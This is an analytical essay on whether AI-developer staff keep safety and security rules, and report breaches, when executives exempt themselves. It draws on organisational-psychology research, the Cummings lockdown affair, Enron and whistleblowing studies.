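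Research on the police and the army raises the same concern. Tyler, Callahan and Frost (2007), in *Armed, and Dangerous (?)*, gave anonymous questionnaires to city police officers, federal agents and American soldiers in Iraq. These people work in strict hierarchies but make many decisions that no superior sees, which may also be true of safety researchers. Perceived legitimacy and moral values were both important influences on whether they followed rules. But Tyler and colleagues also note that the military uses legitimacy in training to overcome soldiers' moral reluctance to kill. Soldiers who let a legitimate authority decide what is right stop treating their own values as relevant. Staff who revere their AI lab's founder might likewise put up little resistance if he asked them to bypass a safety commitment.

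People also break rules that they accept as legitimate. Gill's *Rule Breaking in Organizations* reviewed 254 publications and sorted their explanations by whether the rule-breaker meant to help or to harm, and by whether the impulse came from the person or from those around them. An engineer who cuts a test short so that her team can meet a launch date may respect the testing rule but care more about helping her colleagues. *The Social and Organizational Psychology of Compliance* cites a study in which a selfish organisational culture made employees more likely to accept bribes, whatever their personal norms.

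### Why surveys can't settle the cause

Most of this evidence comes from asking employees, at the same time, what they think of their employer and how well they behave. People who like their jobs will tend to answer both questions favourably. Suppose that general satisfaction correlates at 0.5 with both their answers about legitimacy and their answers about rule-following, and that nothing else connects the two. Those answers will still correlate at 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), even though changing employees' views of the company's legitimacy would not change their behaviour. In Borry and colleagues' survey, consistency and attitudes to following rules correlated at only 0.21.

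Following a rule could also lead staff to see it as legitimate. An employee who has spent years following a tedious procedure may decide that it must be legitimate because she doesn't want to believe she wasted her time.

Supervisor ratings partly solve the problem, because someone other than the employee judges the behaviour. But supervisors probably give better ratings to cheerful employees, who probably also think better of the company. Supervisors also can't see what staff do when nobody is watching. The second study's supervisor ratings are therefore weakest as a check on deference, the behaviour a developer most needs to understand.

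In a 2017 review of research on procedural justice and obedience to the law, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accepted that people who feel fairly treated tend to report more respect for the law and better compliance, but argued that researchers had not shown that feeling fairly treated is the cause.

Computer security policies are the ordinary workplace rules most like a developer's rules on model weights. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 95 papers, Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot found that employees' attitudes and personal norms were among the better predictors of compliance with such policies, while expected punishment was among the weaker ones. This fits Tyler and Blader's account, but the evidence has much the same weakness, because many of the underlying studies relied on what employees said about their own compliance or intentions.

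Official records are better evidence than people's descriptions of their own behavior, which may be flattering. Tyler (2009), in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, describes a study of Australians arrested for drunk driving. Over two years, police rearrested 3.3% of those who saw the law as highly legitimate and 15.6% of those who did not. But the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they drank.

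The same article reports a result from a Slovene prison that doesn't fit the theory. Inmates who felt fairly treated broke fewer rules, by their own account and in the prison's records, but their views on legitimacy did not predict whether they followed the rules. If that pattern holds elsewhere, fair treatment may improve behaviour directly, and staff could follow fewer rules when a company acts unfairly, even if they never questioned its right to make them.

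Applying rules consistently probably makes people somewhat more willing to uphold them, since Borry and colleagues found this in an experiment. Seeing rules as legitimate plausibly also makes employees follow them, but the workplace studies do not show how large the effect is.

### Which lab rules need willing staff

Whether staff find a rule legitimate matters less to an AI developer when it can enforce the rule by technical means. OpenAI, for example, runs its frontier training without live internet access, so an engineer can't break that rule by being lazy. For other rules, technical controls can enforce only the easy part.

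| Rule | What a technical control can do | What still depends on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Keep model weights on secured machines | Block copying, or log it | Not looking for a way around the block |
| Train without internet access | Cut the connection | Reporting a gap when they find one |
| Get a review before release | Refuse to launch a model without a sign-off | Giving the reviewers a full and honest account |
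| Test for dangerous capabilities | Confirm that the test ran | Trying hard to draw out what the model can do |
| Report suspected breaches | Provide an anonymous channel | Using it |

Testing depends most on willing staff. The weak evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in 2024 would have passed any automatic check that only confirmed a test had been run. A company can have a second team repeat important tests, but it then relies on that team's diligence. For rules against copying model weights, the national survey's results suggest that staff who expect the company to notice violations will mostly comply, whatever they think of its leaders.

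Technical controls constrain executives less than they constrain engineers. An engineer who hits a block on copying has to stop or find a way around it, but a chief executive can tell an administrator to remove the block. For senior people, even a technically enforced rule depends on whether someone junior is willing to refuse them. Tyler and Blader's surveys provide little evidence about that willingness, because they treated obedience to a supervisor as a sign of legitimacy.

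### Companies whose leaders break the rules

Tyler's exclusion of leaders who break rules for personal profit doesn't cover every leadership exemption. A chief executive who skips one review to launch sooner may sincerely want his staff to keep every security rule, and may not personally profit directly. But the theory's best-known workplace evidence doesn't directly test leadership exemption, because none of the sample questions Blader and Tyler give is about whether senior leaders kept the rules themselves.

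Tyler and Blader argue that leaders who flout ethical codes lose legitimacy. In a discussion of Enron, Tyler also predicts that these leaders' employees will become less committed to company rules. Restraint then has to come from outsiders such as accountants, lawyers and regulators, whose own organisations have shaped their values.

His research also gives a reason to expect a smaller effect. Employees tended to rate their own supervisors as fairer than the company's policies, and *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice* reports that the quality of immediate superiors' decisions affects how legitimate the whole organisation seems. An engineer with a scrupulous team lead might therefore keep following the rules after learning that the chief executive had skipped a review. Research on behavioral integrity and on leaders' own misconduct tests this more directly.

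## What a leader's breach does to compliance

Suppose everyone who works with model weights learns that the executive took a copy home on his laptop and kept his job. Over the next year, more engineers might copy the weights. Or they might leave the weights alone but become careless about other rules, or guard the weights more strictly than before. Researchers have found some evidence for each of these reactions, which probably have different causes.

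### Four ways staff could react

Imitation is the simplest mechanism. People tend to copy those around them, especially those with high status. If staff imitate their leaders, a breach should lead to more breaches of the same rule, but only by people who know about it and can do the same thing. An engineer can imitate an executive who breaks the rules by copying model weights, but she can't imitate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review, because she has no power to release one.

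Staff might instead lose trust in the leader, and then in what the company tells them. That would weaken compliance even with rules the leader never broke, particularly rules that staff follow without knowing the reason, such as an unexplained order to stop using a software tool. Compliance should fall less for rules with an obvious purpose.

An engineer could also infer that the rule doesn't matter. The executive has presumably seen the security team's reports, so if he is willing to take the weights on a plane, she may conclude that theft is less likely than she thought. Or she may conclude that nobody checks. Either conclusion would weaken the broken rule and others like it, especially if the leader has relevant expertise. Staff have more reason to think a test for dangerous capabilities is useless when the chief scientist skips it than when the head of sales does.

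This inference depends on trust, since an engineer who thinks the executive is a fool won't draw conclusions about risk from his behaviour. Losing trust in a leader might therefore protect the rule he broke, even as it weakens other rules. For the same reason, a survey showing high trust in leaders after a breach is not entirely good news.

The effect of resentment is harder to predict. Engineers who put up with a slow connection while the executive works offline may feel cheated and retaliate by taking less care in their work. But they may also follow the rule more strictly, because the breach angers them and they don't want to be like the executive.

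### Surveys of leaders' words and deeds

Most of the relevant research uses surveys to study behavioral integrity, which is how closely followers think a leader's words match their deeds. Davis and Rothstein's 2006 meta-analysis of 12 studies found an average correlation of 0.48 between managers' perceived integrity and employees' attitudes, which included job satisfaction, commitment to the organisation, satisfaction with the leader and feelings about the organisation.

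Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.48 means that differences in how employees saw their managers accounted for about 23% of the differences in their attitudes. Davis and Rothstein did not examine rule-breaking, for which the figure could be far lower. Suppose, for illustration, that these attitudes correlate at 0.3 with following rules, and that a manager's integrity affects rule-following only by changing attitudes. Integrity would then correlate with rule-following at 0.48 × 0.3, or about 0.14, and account for only about 2% of the variance.

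It is also doubtful whether the 12 studies measured behavioral integrity. Simons and colleagues (2015), in *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers*, argue that the studies instead measured related things, such as leaders' general morality and broken promises about employment. For their own meta-analysis, they found 35 samples in which followers had rated the match between a leader's words and deeds. The table shows the average correlations, corrected for measurement error, and the share of variance each one implies.

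| Outcome among followers | Correlation with the leader's behavioral integrity | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the leader | 0.78 | 61% |
| Commitment to the organisation | 0.56 | 31% |
| Performance of assigned tasks | 0.27 | 7% |
| Helpful behaviour beyond the job | 0.26 | 7% |

A leader's integrity correlates much more strongly with what followers think of him than with how they behave. The correlation with trust is so high partly because the two ratings overlap, since an employee who says that her boss keeps his word has nearly said that she trusts him. Task performance is probably the best stand-in for compliance, at least for an engineer whose tasks include safety tests, but Simons and colleagues estimate that its true correlation with leader integrity ranges from almost nothing (0.02) in some settings to 0.53 in others.

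Their results also hint at the mechanism. They tested a model in which integrity builds trust, trust builds commitment, and commitment improves performance. Multiplying the three links (0.72 × 0.55 × 0.23) gives an indirect effect of about 0.09. The model fitted better when they added a direct link from integrity to performance, which was three times as strong, at 0.27. Simons thinks the direct link reflects clarity, because staff have to guess what the job requires when leaders don't act on what they say. If so, a breach does harm mainly by making staff unsure whether the rule matters, and less by reducing their trust in the leader. But these studies didn't measure clarity, and the direct link is whatever part of the effect trust and commitment didn't explain.

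Most of the studies measured everything at one time, so, like the surveys of rule-following, they cannot easily show what caused what. They are also hard to apply to a leadership exemption because they mostly concern direct supervisors, whereas most people at a large AI developer know the chief executive only from a distance. In addition, Simons and colleagues excluded studies of a single broken promise because they define behavioral integrity as a pattern. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about leaders who habitually break their word than about a leader who skipped one safety review.

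Research on "psychological contract breach", an employee's sense that the employer has broken a promise about the job, comes closer to studying a single event. A 2007 meta-analysis that Simons and colleagues use for comparison found that such a breach correlated strongly with mistrust (0.65), but again much more weakly with poorer task performance (0.24) and less helpful behaviour (0.14). A broken promise about pay also hurts the employee directly, which a skipped safety review usually doesn't.

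### Nurses and hypocritical supervisors

*Behavioral Pathways Linking Hypocritical Leadership to Knowledge Hiding in Healthcare* (Ullah, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few survey studies that measure both a leader's hypocrisy and followers' cheating. In it, 299 nurses at a hospital in Pakistan first rated their supervisors on statements such as "I wish my supervisor would practice what he/she preaches more often". In a second survey they reported their own cheating, such as whether they had "made up work activity to look better". Supervisors' hypocrisy ratings and nurses' self-reported cheating correlated at 0.42, so each accounts for about 18% of the variance in the other.

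This is closer to compliance than anything in the meta-analyses. But the gap between the surveys is only weak evidence that the nurses judged their supervisors before they started cheating, because the first survey did not ask about cheating. A nurse who was already inventing work might have rated her supervisor as a hypocrite because it was comforting to think that the supervisor was no better. To rule this out, Ullah and colleagues would have needed to show that cheating increased among nurses who had rated their supervisors as hypocrites.

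The hypocrisy may also have been part of a generally unpleasant workplace. In the second survey, the nurses described how rudely other people at work had treated them. By the coefficients that Ullah and colleagues report, this rudeness statistically accounted for nearly half of the link between hypocrisy and cheating. Hypocritical supervisors may make a ward ruder, and rudeness may lead to cheating, but the result fits equally well with a badly run ward where everything is worse at once. The sample was limited to nurses who were available and willing to take part, and they described their own dishonesty, so the true correlation could be higher or lower.

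### Experiments with dishonest leaders

Outside the laboratory, dishonest people may choose to work for dishonest bosses, which makes it hard to tell whether a leader caused followers' dishonesty. Experiments can avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets which leader. Giovanna d'Adda and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned people to lead small laboratory firms that could earn more by behaving unethically. Leaders influenced their followers' behavior through their statements to the group and the way they allocated pay.

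But a leader who encourages cheating and pays for it differs from one who breaks a rule while telling everyone else to keep it. The experiment is good evidence about a chief executive who tells staff that a model doesn't need its review, but weaker evidence about the executive with the laptop, who probably doesn't want anyone to follow his example.

*Deterrence, Contagion, and Legitimacy in Anticorruption Policy Making* (Boly, Gillanders and Miettinen, 2019) reports a corruption experiment that comes closer to his case. Pairs of participants played two public officials, each of whom could embezzle from a separate fund. Official B decided after seeing what Official A had done. B was more likely to embezzle after seeing A do it, even though A's theft did not affect B's fund.

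In some versions, A also chose how likely it was that the experimenters would detect embezzlement. A higher chance of detection discouraged B. But according to the working paper version, *Deterrence, peer effect, and legitimacy in anti-corruption policy-making*, almost any given chance of detection discouraged B more if an honest A had chosen it than if a corrupt A had. B's risk of getting caught was the same in both cases, so someone who cared only about money and risk would have ignored A's honesty.

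Boly and colleagues call this a legitimacy effect. They may be right, but B might also have felt less guilty about stealing after watching A steal, whatever B thought of A's right to set the policy. Under either explanation, a developer that logs every access to the weights should still deter engineers after an executive's breach, but probably less than it would have before.

Leaders who know that a rule will bind them may write a weaker one. In a related experiment, *Anti-corruption policy making, discretionary power and institutional quality*, Boly and Gillanders found that participants who played officials chose a lower chance of detection when it would apply to them as well. Even those who did not embezzle did this, although on average they did not choose zero. A developer that exempts its leaders could therefore end up with stricter monitoring rules that deter people less, and neither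 experiment shows which effect is larger.

Games of this kind involve modest sums and no risk to anyone's career, and the players have no shared history. They also give one of the four mechanisms little chance to operate, because everybody knows that embezzlement is wrong, and A's theft can't teach B that the rule against it is pointless. An engineer at an AI developer often doesn't know whether a particular safety test is useful, so a leader's conduct could influence her more.

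### Why people resent hypocrites

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue that people object to hypocrites mainly because they deceive others. A hypocrite who condemns bad behaviour seems to promise that he doesn't engage in it, and so gains a good reputation that he hasn't earned. The researchers give less weight to other plausible reasons for disliking him, such as that he contradicts himself, may lack the self-control to live up to his values, and does things he knows to be wrong.

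They tested this in four studies. Condemning a wrong made a person seem more moral, and it did so more than simply claiming to behave well. Participants also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their own conduct. The most informative comparison involved "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act but admit that they do it themselves. They are as inconsistent and weak-willed as other hypocrites, and the only difference is that they don't deceive anyone. Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it.

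If this is right, staff will be angriest with leaders who have won the most credit for being careful. A chief executive who publicly attacks rivals for rushing out dangerous models gets more of that credit than one who says only that his own company runs tests, so he should expect a worse reaction if it emerges that he skipped a review. The theory also suggests that staff will resent a leader less for skipping a review openly than for hiding it, even if the danger is identical.

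Participants in the hypocrisy studies judged people in short written scenarios. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes one of the studies as an online survey of 619 people with four such scenarios. No participant had to decide whether to keep a tedious rule that their boss had broken, so the studies do not show that resentful people break rules.

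### The Cummings affair

The best evidence from a real breach comes from Britain during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 22 May 2020, two newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to prime minister Boris Johnson, had driven about 420 km with his child and his wife, who seemed to have the virus, to stay on his family's property. Lockdown rules forbade the trip. Other senior figures had broken the rules before him, but *The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright 2020), a letter in *The Lancet*, points out that his was the first case that did not immediately end in an apology and a resignation. The case therefore involved a decision to tolerate the breach as well as the breach itself.

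They happened to be running a large survey at the time. Between 24 April and 11 June, 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales filled in 220,755 questionnaires, an average of more than five each. Among other things, people in England rated, from 1 to 7, their confidence in the central government's handling of the pandemic, while people in Scotland and Wales did the same for their own devolved governments.

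Confidence in government fell clearly in England from 22 May, and fell fastest around 25 May, when Cummings defended himself on television. There was no similar fall in Scotland or Wales. The pandemic affected all three countries, so bad news about the virus should have lowered confidence in each of them. Fancourt and colleagues also found that people in England remained as confident in the health service and in their access to food and medicine, which suggests they had not simply become gloomier.

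An announcement on 10 May that England would begin to reopen had already reduced confidence, but confidence had since stabilised and recovered slightly. The further fall therefore looks like a reaction to the affair. The survey can't separate the effects of the journey and the government's defence of it, because they became news almost together, but the timing of the steepest fall suggests that the defence did at least some of the harm.

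The evidence on whether people stopped following the rules is much weaker. Adherence was already declining before the story broke. The gap between England and the other two countries grew in the three weeks afterwards, as it would if the affair had made people in England less careful. But England was also lifting restrictions sooner, and people may relax about all the rules when the government relaxes some of them. The letter used confidence in the health service as a check on the first finding, but it has no similar check on this one. In the week of the story, The New European quoted Fancourt as saying that compliance was still falling but "remains relatively high amongst most groups".

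Comparing countries could also understate the harm, because Scots and Welsh people read about Cummings too, and his journey may have made some of them less careful. The gap between the countries could therefore be larger or smaller than the true effect.

Phone records don't rely on self-reporting, but they don't show clearly whether the Cummings story reduced compliance either. In *Has there been a “Cummings effect” on lockdown compliance?*, Calcea (2020) found that driving and walking rose sharply in Apple's data while the story was in the news. However, England had allowed unlimited outdoor exercise since 13 May, so much of this movement was legal. Movement had also been rising slowly since April, according to Imperial College London's *Mobile data shows high compliance with lockdown rules across the UK* (2020). Other researchers used phone data to track visits between households, which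 are closer to what the rules were trying to prevent. Guernsey Press' *Fewer people obeyed Covid rules as lockdown fatigue set in* (2021) reports that these visits fell by 54.4% in the first lockdown, then rose gradually through 2020 as restrictions lifted. That gradual rise is consistent with either a small Cummings effect or none.

The affair is therefore strong evidence that a tolerated breach can quickly damage confidence in leaders, but weak evidence that it changes what people do. People could lose confidence in the government and still follow the rules, because most had reasons for avoiding infection that had nothing to do with the government. An engineer similarly has reasons for protecting model weights that have nothing to do with her chief executive.

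### People who followed the rules more strictly

Another survey found signs that the affair made some people more compliant. Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020), in *Public compliance and COVID-19*, were following just over 1,000 people in ten British cities and questioned them again on 2–4 June, less than two weeks after the story broke. Of the 96% who had heard about Cummings, 84% thought his actions unjustified and 68% said they felt angry.

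Those who felt angry were more likely to say they kept their distance from others, and less likely to think it acceptable to bend the rules. On this evidence, Cummings may have become an "anti-role model", someone whose behaviour shows people how they don't want to behave.

The same survey found an effect in the other direction. The roughly 16% of participants who thought it was all right to bend the rules when they needed to were less likely to keep their distance or cooperate with contact tracing. This cynicism predicted compliance at least as strongly as any other factor in the analysis, including fear of catching the virus. It was also strongly related to the belief, held by 84% of participants, that people in power bend the rules when they need to. Jackson and colleagues say the two effects partly offset each other and describe their data as provisional.

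It isn't certain that either anger or cynicism changed how well people complied. The people who had sacrificed most to keep the rules had the most reason to be angry, so their anger may not have made them more careful. Cynics may have been bending the rules since March and used Cummings as an excuse. Jackson and colleagues also estimated the effect of anger while holding cynicism and the other factors constant. If the story made people both angry and cynical, its overall effect on them would depend on which effect was stronger, and the survey doesn't show that.

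The answers are also self-reported, and most people overrate their own behaviour. *Social norms, social identities and the COVID‐19 pandemic* (Neville, Templeton and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 92% of respondents rated their compliance as better than average.

Neville and colleagues explain the anti-role model by arguing that people take their norms from groups they belong to. His journey would suggest to people that they didn't need to follow the rules if they saw Cummings and the government as part of their own group, but if they saw him as an outsider, breaking the rules would become something that other people do. The theory is sensible, but Jackson and colleagues measured anger, not whether people saw Cummings as an outsider, and people can be angry with members of their own group.

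If the theory is right, it isn't very reassuring for an AI developer. Staff chose to join the company, many of them own part of it, and they often admire the person who runs it. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of its employees threatened to leave unless he returned, so few of them can have seen him as an outsider. The theory also suggests that teams will react differently to the same breach. If a head of product skips a review, safety researchers who think of the commercial side as "them" might become stricter, while product engineers become more relaxed. Nobody seems to have tested this at an AI developer.

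Security could get worse even if most people become stricter. Suppose 100 engineers all follow the storage rule before they hear about the executive's laptop. Afterwards, 97 are angry and become even more careful, while three turn cynical and each copy the weights. An employee survey might well show higher average compliance. But if each copy has an independent one in ten chance of theft in a year, the three copies create a 27% chance that someone steals the weights. Extra care by the other 97 does little to offset this risk, because they weren't going to copy the weights anyway. For rules of this kind, the harm from a breach depends on how many people it turns into cynics.

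### Leaders whom people forgive

Staff might not hold a breach against their leader. Social psychologists call a group's leniency toward its own leaders "transgression credit". In two experiments, one about bribery and one about blackmail, people judged an offender who led their own group less harshly than an ordinary member of it, or a member or leader of another group. The seriousness of the offence made no difference, nor did whether it had served the group.

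Transgression credit would explain why some leaders survive scandals that would end anyone else's career. But the experiments measured how harshly people judged the offender, not whether they went on to behave like him, so they don't show that such leaders do less damage to compliance. Forgiveness should reduce resentment and preserve trust, but it does nothing to stop imitation. It may also strengthen the inference that the rule doesn't matter, because one way to forgive a leader is to decide that what he did wasn't so bad. An engineer who still admires the executive may be more likely to copy the weights than one who despises him.

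Leaders who break rules with good motives create a similar problem. Researchers call breaking a rule to help the organisation or its stakeholders "pro-social rule-breaking". For instance, a manager might let an employee in financial trouble draw her salary early. *Can proactively confessing obtain your embrace?* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 283 pairs of supervisors and subordinates in Shanghai. Supervisors who broke rules for such reasons asked their staff for more feedback, and staff whose supervisors did this spoke up more.

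So a well-meant breach can accompany good relations between leaders and staff. But Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which leaders' well-meant rule-breaking led employees to do the same, and a survey in which more than 80% of participants admitted to such rule-breaking. This is unsurprising, since people can copy a well-meant breach without thinking badly of themselves. Such breaches do little harm when the rule concerns salary advances or use of the photocopier, and they may even show that the rule is silly.

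A safety review is different, because the people who skip it may not know what they have missed. An executive at an AI developer can also easily justify skipping one by saying that a delay would let a less careful competitor get ahead, and he may believe it. An engineer who accepts this reasoning can apply it to her own work and cut a week of capability testing to two days to help the more careful company win. Because she would be neither cynical nor resentful, a survey of staff morale would not detect a problem.

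### When an AI developer should expect spillover

A leader's breach can weaken other people's compliance only if they know about it. Only a few senior people at OpenAI seem to have known about the disputed review of GPT-4 Turbo when it happened, so it can hardly have changed how engineers behaved that year. Secrecy delays the reaction but may well make it worse, because people seem to strongly resent false signals. xAI's release of a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty was visible from the start, so anyone there who ran safety tests could judge how much the limit mattered.

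The company's response probably affects compliance more than the breach itself. In the Cummings affair, confidence fell fastest when he defended himself, whereas earlier offenders had resigned. A developer should expect more staff to break the rule if the executive keeps his job and system access. The effect is likely to be greater if colleagues publicly explain why the rule didn't apply to him, because engineers may then ask whether it applies to them.

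Spillover also depends on whether staff have the opportunity to break the same rule. Most employees can't bypass a launch review, so a chief executive who does so will have few direct imitators. Staff are more likely to start treating the review as a formality. They might hand in thinner reports or test the model less thoroughly, because they doubt that the outcome depends on what they find. A breach of a storage rule is easier to imitate, but a company can log copying and block much of it.

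A leader's breach does the most damage to compliance when staff can't see the rule's benefits. If an executive skips a review and nothing bad happens, his staff may conclude that the review was unnecessary, even if the company was just lucky. This is a reason to share Rosie Campbell's concern about the precedent set by Microsoft's test in India. By contrast, engineers who have seen someone try to steal model weights are unlikely to dismiss the risk of theft because a leader exempted one laptop from the security rules.

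Immediate colleagues can keep people following a rule after its author has broken it. *Us and them* (Jackson and Bradford, 2021) found that people in the first British lockdown used compliance to signal that they belonged to a group facing a common threat. If a security team takes pride in its habits, a distant executive's behaviour may hardly affect its compliance. The rules also have to be clear enough for colleagues to know how to follow them. Jackson and colleagues found that belief in the law's legitimacy did not predict compliance in April and May 2020, when the lockdown was simple. It did predict social distancing in early June, when people were less sure what the rules allowed. If the same holds at an AI developer, a loss of legitimacy will matter most for vaguely worded commitments, such as a promise to test a model "adequately".

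The studies suggest that a known and tolerated breach will quite reliably cost leaders trust, but will probably change most people's behaviour only slightly. No study supports a specific figure for rule-breaking at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer could estimate one from its own records by comparing teams that learned of a breach early with teams that learned of it months later. If the first group began running shorter safety tests or filing paperwork later while the second group did not, the breach would be the likely cause. Such records would be more useful than another survey because they show what staff did when they didn't think anyone was studying them.

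## Whether staff will report a senior breach

If an engineer sees an executive break the storage rule by copying model weights to his laptop, her own compliance doesn't protect that copy from theft. The company can't delete it until someone tells a person with the power to do so. Telling that person is whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, whether inside the organisation, such as the security team, or outside it, such as a newspaper.

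### Five steps before a report

To report the breach, the engineer has to notice it, judge that it is wrong, believe that a report would achieve something, accept the risk of retaliation and find someone to tell. As an illustration, if she has a 0.8 chance of getting past each step once she has passed the ones before it, the chance that she reports is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

An executive's rank can interfere with every step of reporting a breach. Few people see what a chief executive does, and a skipped review is especially hard to notice because nothing happens. A junior employee who does notice may assume that the executive has a waiver she hasn't heard about. Mira Murati knew to check with Jason Kwon, but many of her colleagues wouldn't have known whom to ask. The junior employee may also doubt that anyone would discipline an executive, especially one who may have a say over her pay.

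Suppose an executive's rank leaves three of the steps at 0.8 but lowers the other two, an employee's belief that a report would work and her willingness to risk retaliation, to 0.45 each. The chance that she reports him falls to 0.8³ × 0.45², or about 0.10. Most of his breaches could therefore go unreported even if staff are not terrified of him.

### What people do when they see wrongdoing

People overestimate their willingness to report. In a 2012 experiment by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange, an experimenter told 149 students in Amsterdam that a study of sensory deprivation had made earlier participants panic, then asked them to recommend it to their friends. The students could complain anonymously to an ethics committee by putting a form in a mailbox. About 77% wrote the recommendation and 9% complained. Of 138 other students who heard the situation described, 65%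 predicted that they would complain. The students in the experiment had no job to lose, so fear of retaliation can't explain much of their silence.

An AI developer that surveys its staff will probably overestimate how many would report a senior breach. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 26 samples with 18,781 people, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with intentions to report than with actual reporting.

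The belief that reporting won't change anything seems to deter people at least as much as fear of reprisal. In a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, federal employees gave more weight to whether their agency would act on a report than to whether it would punish them. That may be partly because citing futility is more flattering than admitting fear. About a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals.

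Staff probably risk more retaliation when the person they report is powerful. In a 2003 study of 1,167 public-sector employees, Lilia Cortina and Vicki Magley found that retaliation against people who spoke up about mistreatment depended partly on how powerful the wrongdoer was. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower claimed to have lost their job, resigned under pressure or lost responsibilities. These were public accusations of serious fraud, so the figure is weak evidence of what would happen to someone who quietly emails the security team.

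### Leaders who make it easier to speak up

Researchers call speaking up about hazards at work "safety voice". In *Ethical leadership supports safety voice by increasing risk perception*, Cakir, Wardman and Trautrims (2022) surveyed 511 employees of British companies early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The employees rated their line manager's ethics and said how likely they were to raise the subject of coronavirus, for instance with the people in charge. The ethics ratings correlated with likelihood of speaking up at 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance. How serious employees thought the virus was correlated more strongly with speaking up, at 0.40.

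Employees who rated their managers as ethical were much more certain what to do if they found others behaving unethically. Once Cakir and colleagues took this certainty into account, the remaining link between managers' ethics ratings and employees' willingness to speak up about safety was too small to distinguish from chance. A company may therefore be able to encourage reports by telling staff exactly what to report and to whom, even if its leaders are unpopular. But the survey measured intentions, and raising a concern about a virus doesn't accuse anybody. Employees willing to do that might still not report a breach by their manager.

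Hospital studies are a closer comparison for safety rules at an AI developer, because nurses must both follow protocols and admit when they haven't. These duties can conflict, since a head nurse who insists on the protocol makes it more embarrassing to admit breaking it. Hannes Leroy and colleagues (2012) studied 54 nursing teams and found that teams whose head nurses matched their words on safety with actions gave safety a higher priority and felt safer admitting mistakes.

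Leroy and colleagues also looked at how many treatment errors nurses reported to the head nurse. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer errors, presumably because they made fewer, while teams that felt safer admitting mistakes reported more. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of safety by itself. An AI developer that receives no reports about its executives may have well-behaved executives or frightened staff. It could find out which by comparing reports with breaches it detects in other ways. If access logs show ten unauthorised copies of the weights and staff reported only one, that suggests they are afraid to report.

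Jonathon Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues (2013) followed 658 nurses over time and again linked leaders' integrity on safety to nurses following safety rules and feeling safe enough to speak up. Both studies suggest that when a leader exempts himself, staff could commit more breaches and report fewer of them. However, the nurses were mostly reporting their own mistakes and injuries to a leader, and neither study measured whether they would report the leader to somebody else.

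### When the wrongdoer controls the channel

Enron is a well-documented case of a report going to the wrong person. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She wrote anonymously at first and then met Lay in person. Her concerns included Andrew Fastow's partnerships, which Lay had approved.

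Lay gave the inquiry to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had advised Enron on some of the deals, and the firm agreed not to second-guess the accounting. Two days after Watkins met Lay, one of the firm's lawyers also advised Enron on the risks of dismissing her and noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. In October the firm reported that the facts did not justify a wider investigation. Watkins kept her job, but Enron was bankrupt by December.

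Lay may have believed that his deals were sound, but he could still choose the investigators, limit what they examined and learn who had complained. An executive in this position can weaken an inquiry without ordering a cover-up, because lawyers and compliance staff who depend on him will probably give him the benefit of the doubt. He may also be able to treat the complaint itself as an offence, for example by calling it a leak. Staff who are considering reporting a breach therefore have more reason to fear the consequences and less reason to expect that reporting will help.

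Congress responded by taking control of one reporting channel away from executives. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, to set up procedures for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. Anthropic now falls under this rule, but the rule doesn't require a similar channel for complaints about a skipped safety test.

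In 2023, Ilya Sutskever bypassed Sam Altman by sending his memo about him only to OpenAI's independent directors. The board dismissed Altman, but he was back within days and most of the independent directors lost their seats. A junior employee could reasonably conclude that her own complaint would have no chance if one backed by the chief scientist and a majority of the board had failed.

### Five witnesses

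Most leaders can't break a safety rule entirely alone, so somebody else could usually report the breach, but may not. If *n* witnesses each report independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the results for five witnesses.

| Chance that each witness reports | At least one of five reports | At least two of five report |
|---|---|---|
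| 0.3 | 83% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 8% |

A company can therefore go from probably hearing about a breach to probably not hearing about it, even if every witness remains somewhat willing to report. The chance of getting a second witness, whom investigators may need if the leader denies the accusation, falls even more, from about a half to less than a tenth. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which has only one witness, shows how much difference a second would make.

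It is unrealistic to assume that the five witnesses decide independently, since they may all work for the same executive and have watched the same colleague lose her job. Suppose the whole staff is equally likely to be relaxed or frightened, and each witness reports with probability 0.5 if relaxed and 0.1 if frightened. The average probability is still 0.3, but the chance of at least one report falls from 83% under independence to 69%. In a more extreme case, where the probabilities are 0.6 and 0, the average is again 0.3, but the chance of at least one report is only 49%, and no number of extra witnesses could raise it above 50%.

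Witnesses may also leave reporting to one another. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only witness, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people could hear it too. If five witnesses each had a 31% chance of reporting and acted independently, the chance of at least one report would be 84%, about the same as with a single witness.

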